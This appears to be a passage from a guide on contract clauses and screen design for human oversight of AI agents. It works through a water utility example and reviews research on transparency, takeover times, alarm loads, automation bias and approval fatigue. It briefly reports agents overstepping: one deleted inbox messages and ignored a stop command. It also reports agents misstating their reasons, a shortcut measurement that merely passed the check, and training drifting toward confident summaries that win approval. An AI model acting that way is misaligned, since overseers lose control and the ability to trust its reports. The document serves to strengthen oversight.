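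The provider may still claim that something on the operator's screen is a trade secret. The contract should require the provider to display the information while the two companies dispute the claim, and require the operator to keep it confidential. If the provider could withhold it in the meantime, the operator might spend months deciding on releases without it.

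## What the person must be shown

The water operator has 90 seconds to judge each hard-to-reverse action, and everything she reads on the screen takes some of that time. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied for decades what people in her position need to see. Much of their work starts from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.

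### Situation awareness and the transparency model

The American engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides situation awareness into three levels. At the first, the operator perceives basic facts, such as that tank four is 71% full and its release valve is about to open. At the second, she understands what those facts mean together, which is that the agent is about to empty a tank that isn't overfull. At the third, she foresees that the district will be short of water by evening. Each level depends on the one before, but an operator can read every number correctly and still fail to understand what they mean together.

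Endsley's levels describe a person's knowledge of the world. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, adapted them to describe what an interface should reveal about a software agent. Their model also has three levels:

1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why it is doing it: the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints it took into account.
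3. What it predicts: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation a person may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That would save the water operator some reading, but it is risky when the agent's information is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that tank four is nearly full, the agent will predict a harmless release, and neither the action nor the prediction will look odd. The operator could spot the mistake only from the agent's reason, so one line of explanation is worth the few seconds it takes to read.

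Chen and colleagues don't expect a more transparent agent to win more trust, since people should trust an agent less if a display shows that it is unreliable. The operator needs to accept the agent's good decisions and reject its bad ones. She might instead let a bad release through or stop a good one. She might also correctly stop a bad release but then open the wrong valve herself, which is a separate kind of error in the report.

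They did expect workload to rise, because a person with more on the screen has more to read. To counter this, they suggested having the software work out the projections and showing information as pictures where possible. For instance, a thicker line on the operator's map could represent a larger flow, which she would take in faster than a figure in litres per second.

### Eight fields for the screen

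For an agent like the water utility's, the model translates into eight fields.

- **Goal.** What the agent is trying to achieve, such as preventing an overflow.
- **Current action.** What the agent is about to do or is doing, and how far it has got. "Release announced, valve closed" is different from "release under way".
- **Target.** What the action will affect, under the name the operator uses, and how much of it. She knows "tank 4", not "V-T4-02".
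- **Authority used.** The rule or instruction that permits the action. If the agent may release 500 cubic metres and is about to release 5,000, she can stop it without knowing anything about hydraulics.
- **Main reason.** The fact on which the decision most depends, where it came from and, if possible, what reading would have changed the decision.
- **Confidence.** How far to rely on that reason, and what evidence points the other way.
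- **Next step.** What the agent will do afterwards and what state it will leave the network in.
- **Time left to stop it.** A countdown, with what happens when it reaches zero.

The first three fields come from the model's first level, authority and reason from its second, and confidence and the next step from its third. A visibility clause needs to cover both understanding the agent and how long a person has to stop it. The model covers only understanding, so it has no counterpart to the countdown.

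### Experiments on showing more

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as a commander's intentions or a piece of intelligence.

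Mercado and colleagues found that participants performed better as the display became more transparent. Participants also trusted the agent more and rated it as more usable. Neither their measured workload nor their self-reported workload rose, and they took no longer to respond. The researchers contrast this with earlier research in which more transparency also improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. Extra information therefore doesn't always slow people down, but a drafter can't assume that it never will.

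The experiment differs from the utility's control room in two important ways. The experiment's agent was wrong three times in eight, which keeps people alert, whereas the water agent might make one bad release in a month. The participants also chose between plans, while the operator has to interrupt a release that will otherwise go ahead.

The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because the agent made the same number of mistakes at every level. People may have trusted it too little when they couldn't see its reasons. But a supplier could produce the same rise with a display that was merely reassuring, so a buyer should ignore surveys of how much operators trust the product and ask for evidence that they catch more errors.

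Research on process control is less encouraging for AI agents. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits when they made component-level automation (the kind that might hold one pump at a set pressure) more transparent. They did not reproduce those benefits in their third experiment, which used automation that took over the steps of a procedure. They advise developers to be cautious about assuming that the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent.

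Most of the water agent's 588 routine actions an hour are small adjustments of the kind a component controller makes. A tank release is more like a procedure, because the agent checks the level, chooses a valve, opens it and later refills the tank. The evidence for transparency is therefore weakest for the twelve actions where it matters most. One failure to replicate doesn't rule out a good display of a procedure, but it is a strong reason to test the utility's screen with its own operators before relying on it.

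Suppliers may offer to let each operator choose how much to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency worked no better than fixing it. A fixed display is also easier to inspect, because everyone knows what the operator was shown when something went wrong.

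Several summaries of this research are more positive than Skraaning and Jamieson are. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, looked at five studies that varied the level of transparency, including Mercado's, and reported that information about an agent's reasoning generally brought improvements. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that performance consistently improved across their simulation experiments as agents became more transparent. But Chen developed the model and co-wrote several of the studies in the Australian summary, so the two summaries aren't independent confirmation.

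A utility that wanted its own evidence could borrow the design van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues used for ships. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. They measured situation awareness, mental workload and task performance separately, which is useful because an operator may understand a detailed screen better and still act too late.

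### What overseers of AI look for

The army and process-control experiments predate today's AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. Twelve used such agents daily. The developers oversaw the agents by setting limits before giving them a task, drafting plans with them, monitoring them as they worked, and reviewing the results.

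Most developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it ran, and those who did mostly skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Not watching was also fairly safe, since a developer can usually inspect code before anyone relies on it, but the water operator has no similar chance to check.

When developers did notice trouble during a run, they relied on signs that nobody had designed as warnings, such as an agent working for an unusually long time or a conversation going through too many turns. One developer had found that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things he had never asked for. Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend that suppliers display such signals, for example how long the agent has run and what it holds in memory. The utility could do this for routine actions that aren't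 announced individually. If the agent has adjusted the same pump forty times in ten minutes, the district totals should show this.

The developers wanted to know things that their tools didn't tell them. One was not even sure what reasoning the agent used. Another had received an agent that a different team had set up, and had no say in which AI model it ran on. Others didn't know what happened to the data they sent it. One complained that an agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps a tenth of the time and sounded just as confident when it was. (Whether stated reasons are true is a matter for a later section.)

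Because so much was missing, they used shortcuts. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the work. This is a particular danger with a "next step" field, because an operator who has read what the agent intends to do may assume that it happened. That is another reason to base the "current action" field on the valve's own sensor.

Twelve of the 17 interview participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced users at well-resourced firms. The study also relied on participants' accounts of what they did, not on observation. Despite these limits, the study is useful evidence that people won't necessarily read a live feed just because it is available.

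In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) instead let overseers design the screen. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading students' work in computer science or psychology. Each group first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

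Most participants began by regrading the answers themselves. They soon found they couldn't finish, and felt frustrated or useless. They did better when they looked for answers the AI was likely to have graded wrongly, such as unusual ones or those with full marks or none. But they lacked the information to pick these out with any certainty. One participant said that overseeing the system was difficult because "you don't have much information about the system".

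The screens participants drew on paper grouped answers and showed how confident the AI was, how accurate it had been and which words in an answer had decided the mark. Some participants wanted to start with the marks in which the AI had least confidence, because those most needed their attention. Two groups included only a button for finishing the task, rather than asking people to accept or reject each answer, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to regrade everything.

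Faas and colleagues suggest that an overseer may learn more about the AI's strengths and weaknesses from its average certainty on each type of exercise than from a figure for each answer. The utility could apply this to its confidence field. An overseer learns little from "94% confident" alone, but she has a reason to look more closely if the field also shows that operators stopped four of the last ten releases that relied on this sensor.

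Nobody tested whether the paper screens helped people catch more errors. The group was small, with only 12 people aged 20 to 32, and they were under no pressure to stop a mark before it took effect. Some of their ideas could be harmful in a control room. Two groups wanted the AI to appear as a friendly character, one of them a penguin that danced when a student answered well, but the researchers warn that a human-like AI might bias the overseer.

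### Disclosure on the agent's own terms

The system gives both developers who skim and graders who start over plenty of material but little help in finding a mistake. Samir Passi, one of the researchers on the developer study, regards this as a basic fault in how companies build agents. In *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025), Passi argued that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because they are difficult to observe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes companies for building agents to "surface their own processing on their own terms".

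An agent produces plans, reasoning text and records of its tool use as it works. A supplier can display all of this at little cost, and many do. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that such designs are based on what the system can easily make available rather than on what a person needs to notice. A scrolling list of tool calls, for instance, does little to help anyone see that the agent is still building on a false result from one of them. They also argue that it is easier for a company to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent has done.

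They call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means choosing the few cues that would let a person recognise a failure in time to act on it. Their best example comes from a biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on fruit fly data. In one task, the agent had to work out from video when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher checked a graph with one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both lines rose together, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, without reading the agent's reasoning.

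The utility could use a similar check. If more water is leaving a tank than entering it, the level should be falling, so a small graph of inflow, outflow and level would reveal a broken sensor. This kind of cue comes from measurements of the water and doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

But someone has to choose the cues, and the chosen cues can miss errors. In the same laboratory, an agent that moved data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame, because one language counts from zero and the other from one. The graph would still look right, even though each label described the wrong moment. A selective display also lets its designer leave out whatever is embarrassing, the danger Busuioc and colleagues saw in letting organisations decide what to communicate.

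Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem, and partly agree with it. They reply that people seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that tired operators need breaks and reasonable workloads as well as better screens. This is right as far as it goes, although it is no excuse for a bad screen. (Passi co-wrote four of the works discussed here, including the developer study, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The argument rests mainly on the interviews and the laboratory fieldwork.)

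### How a trace records an agent's run

A drafter needs to know what information an AI agent handles before choosing what the person must be shown. An agent works in a loop. In each model call, the software around the language model sends it text containing its instructions, the goal, what has happened so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The software then makes the tool call, perhaps to read a sensor or set a valve, and adds the result to the text for the next model call. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

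A trace is the part of the log that lists these calls in order, with the time, input and output of each. For a release from tank four, it might show a tool call that read sensor 7, a model call that returned a request to open the valve, a check of the agent's permissions, the announcement to the operator, the command to the valve, and the valve's reply. If the agent passed part of the work to a second agent, the trace should also show which call started the second agent.

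Traces quickly become long. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. The water operator couldn't read that in 90 seconds, and even an investigator with a whole afternoon might struggle to find out why the agents had relied on one source over another.

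The full trace is still worth keeping. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies and gave an answer within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered only when they went back through its work that it had measured a single fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed. If the water agent kept the right pressure by a similar accident, the live screen would not show it, and the engineers would need the trace to find the fault before the pressure went wrong.

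*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants. Operators have to be able to understand and predict what automation does, and after a failure, plant owners and regulators have to be able to trace what it did. For the water agent, the division might look like this.

| Part of the run | Live screen | Log |
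|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context sent to the model | The goal only | Full text, with the version of the model |
| The model's reasoning text | No; one line for the main reason, with its source | Full text |
| Plan | The next step and its expected result | Every version, with the time of each change |
| Tool call that changes something | Yes, in plain words, if it is hard to reverse; otherwise in the district totals | Exact command and inputs |
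| Tool call that only reads something | Only the reading on which the action depends | Every reading |
| Permission check | The rule that allowed the action | The full check, including refusals |
| Errors and repeated attempts | When they affect an announced action or become unusually frequent | All |
| Messages between agents | No | All |
| What the operator saw and did | Confirmation that her command worked | A copy of the entry as displayed, and each button she pressed |

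The last row is easy to forget because the supplier's tracing software normally records what the agent does, not what appears on the screen. Without that row, the utility could prove that sensor 8 disagreed with sensor 7, but not that anyone had told the operator.

The most debatable choice in the table is leaving the agent's reasoning text off the screen. The text may contain the first sign that the agent has misunderstood its task, and an operator with nothing else to do might notice it. But she would have to read the text continuously, which the developers in the interviews didn't do, even though they understood the technology better than most. Software can scan the text for signs of trouble and raise an alert, and the duty engineer can open the full text if she has time.

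### One entry on the operator's screen

Suppose the agent is about to release water from tank four because sensor 7 reports that it is nearly full. The sensor is faulty. A second one in the same tank, sensor 8, gives the true level of 71%. A supplier that simply displayed the trace might give the operator this:

> 14:32:07 INFO valve_ctl.set(id="V-T4-02", state="OPEN") PENDING. Confidence 0.94. Rationale: optimising storage levels to maintain network resilience.

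Every word of it could be accurate. It names an action, a target, a level of confidence and a reason, so the supplier could claim it covers most of the model's three levels. But the operator has to know already which valve V-T4-02 is and that opening it empties a tank into the river. The reason would fit almost anything the agent does. The agent gave its confidence figure without looking at sensor 8, and "pending" doesn't show that she has 90 seconds.

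A better entry would use the eight fields:

| Field | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stop tank 4 overflowing |
| Current action | Release announced. Valve closed |
| Target | Tank 4 to river, 400 cubic metres |
| Authority used | Overflow rule: up to 500 cubic metres without approval |
| Main reason | Sensor 7 reads 96% full. No release if below 80% |
| Confidence | **Low. Sensor 8 in the same tank reads 71%** |
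| Next step | Tank falls to 56% (sensor 7) or 31% (sensor 8), then refills overnight. Below 40%, district 4 loses pressure; one home has a medical need |
| Time left to stop it | 90 seconds, counting down. Valve opens unless you press STOP |

The operator doesn't have to work out which sensor is right. If the tank is at 71%, the release is unnecessary and could cut off someone who depends on the water. If it is at 96%, she can stop the release, ask the duty engineer to check and still allow it later, provided the tank won't overflow in the meantime. An even better entry would show how long she has before it overflows.

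The warning about sensor 8 should come from separate software that compares the two sensors, because the agent may have overlooked the reading or given it too little weight. That software can also put the confidence field at the top when the readings disagree and leave it in small type when they match.

This takes more work than displaying the trace. Somebody at the utility has to give every valve a name that operators recognise, write down the agent's permissions and decide which readings to compare. Whoever does this won't foresee every fault. If both sensors had failed in the same way, the entry would have shown two matching readings of 96% and a release that looked sensible. The operator might still have stopped it if she had remembered that the pumps feeding tank four had been off since breakfast.

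## How quickly it must be shown, and how much one person can follow

An entry with all eight fields would be no use to the operator if it reached her screen a minute late, or if she was still reading the previous entry when the valve opened. A clause requiring visibility "in real time" prevents neither problem. The acceptable delay depends on the process. A ten-minute delay could be harmless while a reservoir takes two days to fill, but not when the operator has only 90 seconds to stop a release.

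A drafter can therefore define real time by the intervention window instead of by a fixed number of seconds. Information arrives in real time if the overseer can notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, and if her action can take effect, all before the window closes:

display delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect ≤ intervention window

The five-second limit on trading alerts covers only the first of the six steps. The drafter should work out how long the other five take before setting a limit like that.

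### The time budget for one release

For the water utility, the budget might look like this.

| Step | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 5 | The announcement travels from the agent to the screen |
| Noticing | 10 | The operator turns from what she was doing and finds the entry |
| Understanding | 40 | She reads it and works out what the release would do |
| Deciding | 15 | She chooses whether to stop it |
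| Acting | 5 | She presses STOP |
| Taking effect | 5 | The command reaches the valve's controller, which cancels the release |
| **Total** | **80** | |

That leaves ten of the 90 seconds spare, counting from when the agent issues the announcement. If the contract instead starts the count when the entry appears on the screen, the operator gains another five seconds.

Understanding takes half the total. The eight-field entry for tank four has about 95 words, which takes about 24 seconds to read at an ordinary adult pace of 240 words a minute. The operator then has 16 seconds to notice that the two sensors disagree and think about what that means. If the supplier added 60 words of reasoning, she would spend nearly all of those 16 seconds reading them.

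Drafters easily forget the last step, which is the system obeying a command to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The utility should test its own button by timing how long the valve's controller takes to confirm the cancellation.

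### What studies of drivers support

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take back control from an automated car, nearly all of them done in simulators. It breaks a takeover into stages much like the utility's: the driver perceives the signal, processes the information, chooses a response, gets her hands and feet into position, and steers or brakes.

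The average is short. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and report an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies running from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. (The range appears to come from the same 520 measurements that Zhang and colleagues collected, so the two reviews don't confirm each other.)

The studies behind the 2.72 seconds stop timing at the driver's first steering or braking movement, and a person can turn a wheel before she understands why. A supplier who cites that figure to argue that 90 seconds is more than people need might therefore be leaving out the time it takes to understand the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter report that drivers who have been looking elsewhere need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated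 Driving* summarises other experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, reacted most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

Even those figures are for reading a road, which drivers have practiced for years. The studies therefore reasonably support the utility's ten seconds for noticing and five for acting, but they provide little evidence for the 40 seconds for understanding a tank release. The utility would have to measure that time with its own operators.

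The spread between people matters more than the average. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, the average takeover took 3.98 seconds and the slowest took 16.30. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when the situation wasn't urgent, according to Claims Journal (2017). In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton advises designers to accommodate the full range instead of the average. If the water operators' 80 seconds were only an average, many of their responses would take longer than that plus the ten spare seconds. The time allowed should be based on a slow response, such as the time within which operators finish 95 of 100 trials.

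Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the signal was a sound or vibration, when they weren't holding a device, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The utility could easily add a chime to each announcement, keep phones off the desk and let operators practise.

People also respond more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over, while drivers in another braked for a red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. Liang and colleagues find that extra time improves takeovers up to a point, but too much makes them worse, and a driver may take an early request for a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long each takeover will need and adding a margin. The utility could similarly guarantee 90 seconds for every release and add more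 when its sensors disagree.

### The load on one operator

The budget assumes that the operator is free when an announcement arrives, which depends on how much else she has to look at.

Suppose the utility asked her to check all 600 actions, at 20 seconds each. That would take 12,000 seconds of work in a 3,600-second hour, enough for 3.3 people working without breaks. Alone, she would check 180 actions and miss the other 420. She therefore could not comply with a clause such as "the operator shall monitor every action" unless the utility hired at least three more operators.

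The twelve hard-to-reverse actions seem easy by comparison. She needs 60 seconds to understand each one, decide and act, so together they take 12 minutes of the hour, or 20% of her time.

But an average hides the overlaps. If announcements arrive at random, one in five will come while she is dealing with an earlier one. The later announcement has only ten seconds to spare, so if she takes longer than that to reach it, she will stop the release too late. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the chance that an announcement waits no more than *t* seconds, for any *t* under 60:

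P(wait ≤ t) = (1 − 0.2) × e^(λt), where λ = 12/3600 per second

The 0.8 at the front is the chance that she is free immediately. The exponential comes from how her backlog rises and falls. Each new announcement adds 60 seconds of work, so if she has less than *t* seconds left when it arrives, it always pushes the backlog past *t*. Over a long period, the backlog must fall past *t* as often as it rises past it. The probability therefore grows with *t* at a rate of λ times its own value, which makes it exponential.

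The formula gives 0.8 × e^(0.033), or about 83%, for ten seconds. The remaining 17% wait too long, about two releases every hour or 50 a day. If she can notice a new entry while she works on the old one, she saves the ten seconds allowed for noticing it, but the share that waits too long falls only to about 14%.

Most of those 50 releases would be harmless. But a bad release is as likely as any other to arrive while she is busy, so even an operator who never misjudged anything would fail to stop about one bad release in six. Manheim and Homewood's measure multiplies coverage, detection and remediation, and her remediation could not exceed 0.83.

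Assuming that releases arrive at random is also optimistic, because in a storm several tanks fill together and the agent may announce five releases at once. She would deal with the first in time, but the second would wait a minute before she began to read it.

### Ways to reduce late responses

The same method gives a rough comparison of the remedies.

| Remedy | Share she reaches too late | What it costs |
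|---|---|---|
| None | 17% of twelve an hour | About two releases an hour go ahead unchecked |
| A hold on each release | None | A release waits for as long as nobody answers |
| A window of 180 seconds | About 0.5% | Every release starts 90 seconds later |
| Six announcements an hour instead of twelve | About 8% of six | The utility has to make the other six safe some other way |
| Two operators who share the queue | Under 2% | A second salary, and each is busy only 10% of the time |
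| Automatic limits | Depends on how many releases they settle | They catch only the faults that somebody foresaw |

A hold works best and adds almost no delay to a typical release. An announcement waits 7.5 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, so she would approve a typical release about 88 seconds after the agent announced it, almost exactly when the valve opens now. But in the exceptional case where she has fainted, a tank could overflow. A hold therefore needs a second person whom the system calls if she doesn't answer, and it suits only releases that can safely wait. It also turns her job into approving releases, which makes a hold less attractive given the evidence on approval fatigue.

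Doubling the window is simple and would leave about one late response every 15 hours. It doesn't help with a burst main, where another 90 seconds of delay may cause the damage. The agent could also wait for each 90-second window to end before making its next announcement. Windows would then never overlap, and the average extra delay would be about 19 seconds. In a storm the delays would be much longer, so urgent releases would still need a way to go first.

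Cutting the number of announcements helps only if the utility honestly reduces the number of releases that need one. Engineers could add a small holding pond so that crews can pump released water back, which makes some releases reversible. If the utility just reclassified six of the twelve as routine, the operator would get fewer announcements but see only half as much.

Automatic limits take up none of the operator's 90 seconds. The agent's software could block any release above 500 cubic metres, or any release while two sensors in the same tank give conflicting readings. The utility should probably use automatic limits for faults it can describe in advance, a hold for releases that can be delayed, and the operator's judgement for the rest. A second operator makes sense during storms, but the contract should specify who answers which announcement, because otherwise each operator may leave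 it to the other.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants were producing more information than people could follow long before AI agents did. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. They could not have read them all, let alone picked out the few that would have explained what was going wrong.

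Under the American industry standard ISA-18.2, an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. Publication 191 from EEMUA, a British association of engineering equipment users, gives similar figures.

The water agent's twelve announcements would use up the allowance. The utility's pumps and chlorine monitors presumably raise alarms too, so the operator would be over the limit before anything unusual happened. The guidance comes more from industrial experience than from controlled experiments, and a plant alarm may be quicker to read than an eight-field entry. Still, a drafter who lets one person receive more than twelve announcements and alarms an hour should have test results to justify it.

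### Looking for something that rarely happens

People also monitor poorly when too little happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

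With the chime, the water operator doesn't have to watch for a flicker. Her difficulty is closer to that of an airport screener, who sees every bag and has to spot the rare dangerous one. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

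If the water agent makes one bad release a month, the operator has to find it among about 8,600 announcements. No laboratory has tested people at that rate for that long, but existing results don't suggest she would do well.

Automation bias adds to this, because the agent has already told her that the release is sensible. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft using gauges, and some also had a computer that pointed out events. When the computer didn't point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those with only the gauges. When it gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds followed it.

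Expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time. These were ratings on a scale, and a borderline mammogram leaves more room for persuasion than a tank that is 71% full. But the operator also reads the agent's reason before she forms her own view, so it could still sway her.

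### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents have a related habit of approving requests without reading them. The largest body of figures comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

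The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was testing a product that removes the requests, so it had a commercial interest in a poor human score. Even if careful professionals did three times as well, they would miss more than half of such commands. If the water operator recognised only 13.6% of bad releases and reached 83% of those in time, she would stop about one in nine. She has better training and a better screen than the testers had, but their decline over a session suggests that putting a hold on too many actions is risky.

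In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under deadline pressure. When approval rates rise, a manager may therefore mistake tiredness for growing trust.

The content of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). For example, one command started a setup script without showing what the script contained. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but 3% of single commands, perhaps because a plan describes something they have an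 opinion about.

An obvious response is to ask the person less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, cut requests by 84%. This works as long as somebody has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

Letting people write standing rules worked less well in Yan's experiment. Yan divided 113 people without a software background into three groups. Each group supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

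The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points below the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points below the AI reviewer. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

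Yan compares three complete designs, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference. It does show that interrupting people less often doesn't automatically make them more careful with the interruptions that remain. For the utility, a rule that requires asking the operator is therefore weaker than it looks, because she may be tired when asked. A rule that forbids release while the sensors disagree avoids this problem because the decision is made in advance.

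### Whether overseeing agents erodes the overseer's skills

Fatigue wears off with sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also does lasting damage, because it takes away the practice that keeps supervisors competent. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less ready she is for the rare emergency the machine can't handle.

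An operator at the utility who once balanced the network by hand knows that tank four drains quickly when the school is open. By this argument, after two years of watching the agent, she would have used that knowledge less and started to forget it. Her replacement would never learn it. The screen would still show both of them the same entry, but neither would have much knowledge to compare it with.

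Mitchell and colleagues add another way the agent could make things worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If a tired operator approves whatever sounds confident, and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent gets better at winning approval while its decisions stay the same. This could happen without anyone intending it, and slowly enough that people mistake it for progress.

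Some of the evidence for lost skill is worrying. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth of the relevant kind fell from 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

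Other evidence comes from settings less like a control room. Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is a different task from monitoring an automated system. They also cite developers' own accounts of boredom. None of this evidence comes from tracking people who oversee AI agents over months to test whether they get worse at it. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer therefore remains a plausible inference from aviation, medicine and office work.

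They propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents. Those that would suit the utility include the following.

- Make the operator think first. She could write down what she expects tank four to do before she sees the agent's proposal. This would not fit into ten spare seconds, but it would fit a release on hold.
- Group related actions, so that she judges a night's refilling plan as a whole instead of valve by valve.
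- Watch for signs of inattention. If she starts to deal with announcements in five seconds instead of 60 and never disagrees, the supervisor should ask why. Errors planted on purpose, or seeded faults, test this more directly.
- Keep up the underlying skill. She might run part of the network by hand for one shift a month.
- Limit the hours, with breaks and rotation between tasks.
- Remove the incentive to approve. The person who checks the agent should not earn a bonus for its output.

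Mitchell and colleagues admit that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know which number their manager watches will adjust their behavior to improve that number. An operator could, for example, wait 60 seconds before each click. They also note early evidence that users dislike designs that keep them from relying too much on a system.

They answer several opposing views, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan, and that agents change faster than habits do. The difference is real, but people do learn from supervising, and pilots have adapted to a great deal of automation through regular training. The disagreement is partly about whether employers will pay for similar training.

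Some argue against expecting better aligned AI, meaning AI that more reliably does what people intend, to make human oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that the law requires oversight now, and that training a model on the approvals of tired people would teach it the wrong lesson. The last point is the most useful to a drafter, because a contract can forbid the provider to treat the operator's clicks as evidence of quality unless someone has checked a sample of them.

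### When nobody can read it all

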